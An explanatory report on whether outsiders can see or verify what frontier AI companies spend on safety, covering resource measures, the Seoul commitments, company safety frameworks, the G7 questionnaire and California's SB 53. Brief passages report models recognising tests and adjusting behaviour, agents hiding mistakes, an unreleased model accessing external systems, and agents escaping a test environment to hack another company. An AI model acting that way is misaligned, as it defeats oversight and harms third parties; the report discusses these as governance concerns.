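# Can outsiders see what AI companies spend on safety? Disclosure rules, ratings and the checking of self-reported figures

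## What safety resourcing is and why outsiders cannot see it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs people who test new models for dangerous abilities, study why models misbehave, build safeguards against misuse and watch for problems once a model is in use. Safety resourcing is the staff, computing power, money and time that a company gives to this safety work.

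The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on how a company finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. With a new model they usually also release a system card, a document describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Readers can learn from these documents which tests a company ran, but seldom how many people ran them, how long they had, or how much of the company's computing power they could use.

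### Four measures

Each kind of resource has its own unit, and a raw count means little until someone divides it by a total.

| Measure | Unit | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time equivalents (FTEs): one person working full time, or several part-timers adding up to one | All research staff, or all employees |
| Compute (computing power) | Chip-hours, or arithmetic operations | Compute for research, or all compute, including what serves customers |
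| Money | Dollars per quarter or year | Total spending on research and development |
| Testing time before release | Days between testers' first access to a model and its release | Days from the end of training to release, or the testing period of the previous model |

The share of compute that a company reports spending on safety can nearly double if it is calculated from research compute alone instead of all compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company should split its compute between customers, safety research and capability research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. It starts from an assumed split of 45 per cent to customers, 5 per cent to safety and 50 per cent to capability. Safety then has 5 per cent of all compute but about 9 per cent of research compute, so a company that wants to look generous has reason to quote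 the second figure.

A headcount counts a new graduate and a senior scientist equally, and it doesn't show whether the team has chips to work with or the authority to delay a launch. It can also be inflated by people who do no research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and of the consequences. For headcount, it recommends counting each team separately and leaving out product, marketing and legal staff.

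Compute figures cover only work that runs on chips, and some safety work needs very little compute, such as reading transcripts of a model's behaviour or thinking through how a criminal might misuse it. Gan assumes in the baseline that half of what a company learns about safety takes no dedicated compute, which is a plausible modelling choice. Chan and colleagues would sort compute by stage, from the first phase of training through evaluation and experiments to serving customers. Safety work falls under several of these stages and has no category of its own, so a company could publish the whole breakdown without revealing how much compute it uses for safety.

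Measuring safety resources in money combines staff and chips in a single figure. But that figure also depends on prices, so if chips get cheaper, safety spending can fall while the amount of work stays the same. Wasted money also raises the figure, just as money spent on useful work does.

Testing time is the least developed of the four, and none of the fourteen measures in Chan and colleagues' paper covers it. A count of days does not show how many testers there were, whether they had the final model or an early version, or whether a bad result could still have stopped the release.

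### Why anyone wants the figures

Resources a company spends on safety can't be used elsewhere, so its spending may be better evidence of its priorities than its statements are. Gan explains this tradeoff for compute. Customers, capability research and safety research compete for the same chips, and a chip-hour spent on safety earns no revenue and does not advance the next model. Anthropic faces this tradeoff because, by its own account, demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

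Companies can make statements about safety more easily than they can commit resources to it, and they can tailor those statements to their audience, whereas an honest count of chip-hours is the same for every reader. On the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company by playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing understates what Anthropic would do. Overstatement appears to be more common. The expert review in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that reassuring public messages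 from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

Safety spending is an imperfect signal, because some of it pays for itself and so involves no sacrifice. Customers like models that follow instructions, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

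Researchers also expect companies that resource safety generously to have a strong safety culture, meaning a shared habit of raising concerns and acting on them even when that is inconvenient. No published study appears to have tested this prediction on AI companies. A test would need an independent assessment of the culture at each of several companies, along with comparable resource figures, which companies have not published.

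Figures on safety resourcing would also let outsiders check companies against proposed targets. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and a more recent proposal for minimum compute shares from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody outside the companies can say how far any of them is from such a target. The closest figure Gan reports is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, which is based on best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. That estimate is not directly comparable with the target set by Bengio and colleagues, which is a share of budgets rather than compute.

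### What AI research staff do to the headcount

Counting safety staff made sense when people did all the research, but in 2026 AI systems do a growing share of it. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and they expect research headcounts to fall if a few people with AI can do the work of many. They also say headcounts might rise for a while, because until automation is complete, AI makes each researcher more valuable, and companies may want more people for whatever the systems still do badly, such as choosing a research direction.

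If a safety team shrinks from 60 people to 40, it may have lost a third of its capacity, or it may be getting through far more work than before by directing thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). An outsider who sees only the headcount cannot tell which has happened. Headcount is still useful for judging oversight, because people have to oversee the agents, and with fewer researchers there are fewer people to notice when an agent has made a mistake or hidden one.

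Compute matters more as AI agents do more of the research. A safety compute figure would now have to include the chips that run the safety team's agents as well as those that train and test models. The figure would understate a company's effort if it left those agents out and overstate it if it counted agents shared with other teams.

Testing time is harder to interpret. Agents can run in a day tests that once took weeks, so a shorter testing period may contain more testing. But the rest of the work does not speed up in the same way. Outside testers must get to know an unfamiliar model, and someone has to read the results and decide what to do about them. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because success in safety is harder to measure. If they are right, a testing period that shrinks in step with faster development should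 worry people, even if the number of tests goes up.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know AI companies' total resources fairly well. *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI, covers the revenue, funding, staff and compute of many frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. The trade magazine R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. To calculate safety's share of these totals, outsiders would also need a safety figure, which is missing.

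People have tried to fill the gap by estimating resources from visible signs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated from the companies' staffing that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents for the whole field, 600 of them technical, up from 400 in 2022. That total indicates the size of the field, but not the share of any one company's staff who work on safety.

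Outsiders can also look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles and dates of companies' research outputs, used a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, and fitted a trend for each company. The author warns readers to discount the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as putting a post on a company's front page. A more serious problem is that counting titles measures output rather than effort. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will also score well without spending any more money.

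Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI cautions that they show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff, so a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because some companies may not have the number themselves. Gan concludes that the companies do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need, and quotes Anthropic's statement that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

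### From a promise to a checked figure

Companies disclose information about their safety resources at four levels, each more informative to outsiders than the last. The examples are invented.

1. A promise to resource safety: "We will always give our safety teams what they need."
2. A description of arrangements: "Our head of safety reports to the chief executive and requests compute every quarter."
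3. A published figure: "In March, 64 of our 800 research staff (FTEs) worked on safety."
4. A checked figure: "An outside auditor compared the March count with payroll and project records and found 58."

An outsider can hardly catch a company breaking the promise, because it contains no amount. The description can be false, and a former employee might expose it, but it would be just as true of a safety team of three as of a team of three hundred. The published figure is specific enough to be wrong, but it is self-reported, meaning that the company supplied it with no outside check. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such figures difficult to verify. Only the checked figure gives readers a reason to believe it without relying on trust in the company. Outsiders' estimates are not part of the sequence, because no company has endorsed them.

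### The case against publishing

Companies have a fair argument for commercial secrecy, though its strength varies by measure. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, because it shows rivals how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing the compute used in the main phase of training. A safety percentage can also be sensitive, because a rival with a good estimate of the total can turn it into an amount. Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. This protects the companies but hides which of them spends little. The secrecy argument is weak for headcounts, because anyone can piece together a rough count from LinkedIn, and companies have most reason to guard salaries and research goals.

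Cost is a weaker objection, because companies already keep staff lists and track research spending for budgets and tax. Compute is the exception, because companies know in detail how many chips they use but not always what for. They would have to build a system that labels each job as it runs, which is a real expense but a modest one for companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on chips.

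The most serious objection to figures like these is that they reward inputs over results. A company can spend heavily on useless safety work, or move existing staff or spending into the safety category without changing what anyone does. The total also depends on what the company counts as safety work. More input may also achieve little. Under Gan's assumptions, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. But results are even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a good test score may make a model look safer than it is. Resource figures are most useful when they are very low, because three people with a week and a handful of chips cannot have tested a frontier model thoroughly, though a large budget would prove little.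 That is enough reason to want the figures, provided nobody turns them into a target.

### The rules and ratings

Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to monitor their models and to have their controls independently audited. However, Gan observes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. Three other sets of rules and two ratings come closer to addressing safety resources.

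The Seoul commitments are voluntary pledges that AI companies made at a 2024 summit, including one about resources. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. The EU Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. It has them report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies on public evidence and on their answers to a survey that includes questions about safety teams. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' risk management based on what they have written down.

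## The Seoul commitments: a public promise of "sufficient resources"

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

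The commitments are voluntary. The text includes no penalty for breaking them and assigns no outside body to check compliance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the agreement, said in the same press release that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". California has since passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is the central promise of the commitments. Companies that sign the voluntary EU Code of Practice agree to supply their frameworks to the AI Office instead.

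Later summits do not appear to have changed the wording on resources. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only one revision, the addition of signatories in February 2025. The declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that governments issued in Paris that month also set no amount for companies' safety work.

### What the companies promised

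The agreement has eight numbered commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces them. In the first five, the companies undertake to:

- assess the risks of their models;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one;
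- keep investing in their ability to do all this.

In commitment VI, the companies promise to adhere to the first five commitments, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

The words "to do so" tie the resources to the first five commitments, which leave most of the detail to each company. A company therefore keeps its promise if it has enough people, chips and money to carry out its own plan. Suppose one company plans two tests for each new model and employs four people to run them, while another plans twenty tests with outside review and employs forty. The second company could be breaking its promise even if the first is keeping its own, because forty people may be too few to carry out the larger plan.

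The promise also doesn't cover all safety work. It covers research into why models misbehave only if the company needs that research to assess or reduce the risks in its plan. Elsewhere in the text, the companies agree to invest in cybersecurity and to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, but again they give no amount, unit or period.

The definitions at the end of the text include the requirement that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text has no similar requirement for resources.

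The vague wording has a reasonable defence. Amazon and Inflection AI signed the same text, and a required headcount that would be trivial for Amazon could be impossible for a start-up. A fixed percentage would suit both better, but it would tempt companies to relabel existing staff as safety staff. The word "sufficient" also keeps the focus on whether the work gets done properly, which is what matters. But outsiders need information to judge sufficiency, so a lot depends on what the companies agreed to publish.

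### Whether a signatory has to publish anything

In commitment VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six commitments, including the one on resources. On a plain reading, each signatory must give the public some account of the resources it has assigned, but it does not have to give anyone a figure. A sentence naming the executive in charge of safety staffing would arguably be enough.

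The companies also kept two exceptions, which let them withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges that balance itself. Neither exception fits a safety headcount, which wouldn't help an attacker and isn't much of a commercial secret, but the second could cover a breakdown of compute. A company that took the text seriously would probably publish its headcount but not its compute figures.

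The companies agreed to share details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Neither side has to announce the exchange, so a government could hold figures on safety staff or compute without the public knowing.

No one outside a company has the job of judging whether its resources are sufficient. Governments may advise on thresholds and receive information, but the text gives them no power to find that a company has fallen short. Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess whether they are keeping their promises, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders play no part. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough for safety, but the public has received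 almost no information about resources.

### Who published a safety framework

Outsiders have been able to check the promise to publish a safety framework, because it had a deadline, the Paris summit, and anyone can see whether a company has published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted twelve companies with frameworks in a SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, also counted twelve in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia.

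Six signatories had published nothing, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had clearly kept their promise. The number may have risen in 2026 as legal duties took effect.

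The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 the largest developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all published fuller versions of their frameworks, although these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

### What the frameworks contain on resources

METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements, such as thresholds, security and accountability, but resources were not among them. Finding out what companies promise about resources therefore requires reading the frameworks themselves. Four of the most important are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026).

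| Company | Provision on resources | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Oversight of "the allocation of sufficient resources" | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "Resourcing the implementation" of the framework | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind | None in its section on governance | Nobody named |
| Meta | Sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources" | Chief AI Officer |

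None of these provisions states an amount. On the scale from a promise to a checked figure, the Seoul commitment is a promise. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also describe who is responsible for keeping it.

Meta's wording is the most specific. It covers staff, money and compute, and requires enough of them for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This is a better standard than the Seoul text's because an outsider could compare Meta's work with what other leading companies do. But the Chief AI Officer must supply the resources, supervises the director who receives them, and approves the release of models, so a director who thought the budget too small would be complaining to the person who set it.

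Meta has also promised to publish a preparedness report for each major model release, describing the "time and resources spent" on evaluations. This could produce real figures, and readers can check each report to see whether Meta has kept its promise. "Three weeks and 12 staff" would satisfy the wording, but so might "significant time and resources", and Meta may redact trade secrets.

OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing the framework but does not promise that the resources will be sufficient. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can recommend investments it thinks upcoming models will need. The leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. However, a committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

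In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility names the OpenAI companies that must comply with each law but does not mention staff, money or compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the older framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. Pausing a run of that size is expensive, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a clause about resourcing.

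The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is a single paragraph. It covers the "roles" and "responsibilities" in the Seoul text but omits the "sufficient resources". Elsewhere in the framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than the company puts into assessing them, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. That is sensible, but the framework doesn't state how much effort the company makes, so readers can't tell how conservative the tests need to be.

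Anthropic backs its resources clause with more checks than the other three. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and about once a year Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could easily confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer exists and has the duty to oversee resources. But Anthropic limits this review to procedure, so it won't cover whether the resources were sufficient. Other outside experts will comment publicly on some of the company's risk reports, but they must keep confidential details to themselves, and the policy lists a model's cost as an example.

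Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, a list of goals it grades itself against. It introduced the roadmap in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), partly to force itself to commit resources to work that might conflict with its commercial priorities. One goal was to "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic calls moonshots. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that it had launched the planned moonshots, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed ones. The announcement doesn't include a budget or headcount, so outsiders can't tell from it how large the projects are.

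### How a company can make its resources sufficient

A company that cannot meet its own safety plan can add resources or change the plan. Anthropic changed its plan in October 2024, five months after Seoul. The first version of its policy required it to test its models at least every three months. When the company reviewed its own compliance, it found that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months.

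Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. This may well be true, since a careful test twice a year can be more useful than a hasty one every quarter. More testers might also have made the quarterly interval workable, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they would have. Anthropic could meet the Seoul commitment either way, because a team too small for quarterly tests may be sufficient for half-yearly ones.

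Anthropic's earlier testing method included using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. In the same revision, the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from people trying to misuse the model, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date. The new standard could require more than 1 per cent if the likely attackers are well funded, but it is much harder to check. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could compare the compute it used with the 1 per cent figure, whereas the expected effort of an attacker is a matter of opinion.

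Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic keeps a public log of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification. They point out that without a public log, an outsider can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat. They also found much discretionary language, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. The resources clauses are hard to check for the same reason.

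### The G7 questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7) large economies has a separate voluntary scheme with more direct questions about safety investment. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

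One part of the questionnaire covers research and investment to advance AI safety. Companies are asked how they advance this research and which projects they take part in, but not how much they spend or how many people they employ on it, so a company can answer in full by listing its papers and partnerships. Any figure a company gave would be voluntary, self-reported and based on its own definition of safety research.

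The questionnaire does have one advantage over the Seoul commitments: every company answers the same questions. If the OECD added a question about how many full-time equivalents work on safety, and defined who counts, readers could compare the companies that answered and see which didn't.

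## California's SB 53 and similar state laws

California was the first American state to require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which was the central promise of the Seoul commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its text.

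### Who must comply and what they must disclose

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

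Companies don't have to publish the number of operations, so outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above the threshold. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change these definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which companies they cover.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The law leaves out much of what a company might call safety work, such as reducing bias or protecting children who use chatbots.

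| Document | Who must produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | The state |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The state |

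The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal governance. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. In 2024, before the law, Anthropic decided to test its models every six months instead of every three. A change like that would now probably need a public explanation.

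A transparency report contains basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card.

The other two documents go to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. Large developers send it a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both documents are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the agency will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report containing anonymised,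 combined information about incidents.

### No duty to disclose resources

SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how many people work on safety, what they cost, how much compute they use or how long they test a model. The only cost and staffing analysis the law calls for is of CalCompute, a computing cluster that the state may build for public use.

A few provisions come close to requiring companies to disclose the resources they put into safety. The framework has to cover "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could give the size of its safety team there, but a paragraph about who reports to whom would also meet the requirement. Likewise, a company could describe "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" by giving the number of evaluators and the days they spent with the model, or just by naming two organisations.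 The transparency report must give the model's release date but not the date testing began, so readers can't work out the testing time from it.

In its opening findings, the legislature states that public safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is the closest the law comes to setting a standard of effort, but it is a statement of intent that nobody can enforce.

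An earlier draft of the bill might have revealed more. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it would have required large developers to describe "in specific detail" their procedures for testing for catastrophic risk. The final version requires them to say only how they "approach" the subject. A California Assembly committee listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the late amendments.

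SB 53's omission of safety headcounts fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy while trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices. Only the companies know their safety headcounts, and reporting a headcount takes much less work than producing a risk assessment. The legislature could have asked for headcounts as evidence without dictating how companies work.

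### What the law does to a published figure

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the documents the law requires, so both could apply to a blog post or an interview. For example, the first ban could apply if a company falsely announced that 64 of its 800 research staff work on preventing catastrophic risks.

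The statute's word "misleading" could cover relabelling. If the company reached 64 by moving 30 engineers into the safety category without changing their work, the number could mislead even if all 30 were on the safety team's staff list. But the Attorney General would first have to show that the statement was material, a term the statute does not define, and an error of six people might not qualify.

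The company would then have a defence if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a number that an executive sincerely believed could still fail the second if no competent manager would have accepted it. A company that counted generously but published its definition would probably pass, because there is no standard definition of safety staff. The defence sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it also means that the ban works best against figures that someone inside the company knew to be wrong.

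A company is unlikely to need redaction to hide its safety spending, because it can leave the figure out. If it included the figure in a required document, it could redact it only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It would have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. That requirement doesn't cover the payroll and computing records an investigator would need to check the figure.

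The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, although smaller ones are also forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk. Based on R&D World's figure for the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends $1 million on research and development about every half hour. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a false claim repeated in several system cards might cost more. Even then, bad publicity would probably worry a company more than the fine.

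These rules give cautious lawyers a reason to advise against publishing a spending figure. The law does not require one, and a company that publishes it takes on a small legal risk that it could avoid by publishing nothing. The ban makes published figures somewhat more believable but probably also less common.

### Who can report a false statement

An outsider who suspected that the figure of 64 was wrong would have little evidence to check it against. Employees might know whether it was accurate, and SB 53 gives some of them whistleblower protection.

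SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not protect employees for telling a journalist.

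Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send an employee who files a report monthly updates on any investigation, and each quarter they must share the reports with directors and officers, except those the employee has accused. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

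Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The CalMatters summaries show that the earlier text protected "an employee" and the final text "a covered employee". This excludes many of the people who know most about safety resources. A tester on the safety team knows that the team is short of chips, but the finance manager who sees its budget and the engineer who divides up the company's compute may have no responsibility for critical safety incidents.

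Employees not covered by SB 53's whistleblower provisions still have some protection. California already had a general whistleblower law that protects employees who report a violation of law to the authorities, and SB 53 expressly preserves it for them. A finance manager who had reason to believe that a published safety budget was false could use that law. But SB 53 doesn't entitle the manager to use its new anonymous channel, and it doesn't protect the manager for warning about a danger that breaks no law, such as a safety team that seems too small.

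One amendment helped whistleblowers by broadening the provision on anonymous internal reports. A draft covered false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The final version covers any violation of the act, including those statements and a company's failure to follow its own framework.

### An example: "adequately resourced"

Suppose a large developer's framework describes its safety team as "adequately resourced", but an employee who tests whether models help with biological weapons disagrees. The team has five people, and it ran six of the framework's ten tests before the last release.

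The employee's job makes her a covered employee. She can report anonymously inside the company, and the directors should then hear of it within a quarter, or she can go straight to the Attorney General. Her opinion that five people are too few would be weak evidence of a violation, because the framework doesn't specify a number of staff. The four missing tests are much stronger evidence, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. A message from her manager admitting that the team could not do its job would be even better. If she took her complaint to a newspaper, she could not count on SB 53's protection.

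The Attorney General can investigate and sue. General California law allows subpoenas during an investigation, so investigators could ask for the test records, staffing requests and internal messages. The Attorney General could then argue that the company broke its framework by skipping tests, or that "adequately resourced" was misleading. The first argument is easier to prove. Against the second, the company would reply that adequacy is a matter of judgement and that its judgement was honest and reasonable. It would probably win unless its own managers had written otherwise. Even if the Attorney General won, SB 53 provides only for a penalty, so a court could not use it to make the company hire anyone.

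Members of the public can read the framework and contact the company, which must provide a way to do so. They can complain to the Attorney General, but they cannot sue under the act themselves. They can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a shortage of staff doesn't count as one. They can't obtain the employee's report through a records request. The Attorney General may share it with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Otherwise, the public may learn of it only through a yearly anonymised summary, which the Attorney General must produce from 2027.

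If the framework promised a specific number, such as at least 20 full-time equivalent staff on biological testing, the investigators could compare it with the payroll and would hardly need to argue about whether the staffing was adequate.

### The first year of SB 53

Some companies wrote new documents for SB 53 in addition to their voluntary policies. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

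Where a company puts its promise about safety resources affects whether the state can enforce it. SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its "frontier AI framework". Meta promises sufficient staff, money and compute in its safety framework, so if it relies on that document to satisfy SB 53, the promise is legally binding, though a breach could be hard to prove. OpenAI's clause on resources is in its older Preparedness Framework, and the responsibility section of its newer document doesn't mention them. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could underfund the older plan without failing to comply with its framework, though a false statement about the funding might still break the law.

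An early dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about the wording of a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity ability. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. The company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and held that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A phrase like "sufficient resources" would be easier to dispute than a rule about specific safeguards.

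SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover a serious event. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the event did not meet the threshold for a report. Under the law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model is reportable only if someone is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable. So is a model's deception of its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047.

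Outsiders can't yet judge how well companies have met these reporting duties, because the quarterly summaries and incident reports are confidential and the state's first combined report is not due until 2027.

Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that it has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi is more favourable, arguing that the approach behind SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but agrees that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. On safety resources, the text of the act supports ARI's view, because state officials receive summaries written by the companies and the act does not provide for routine inspections of the underlying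 records.

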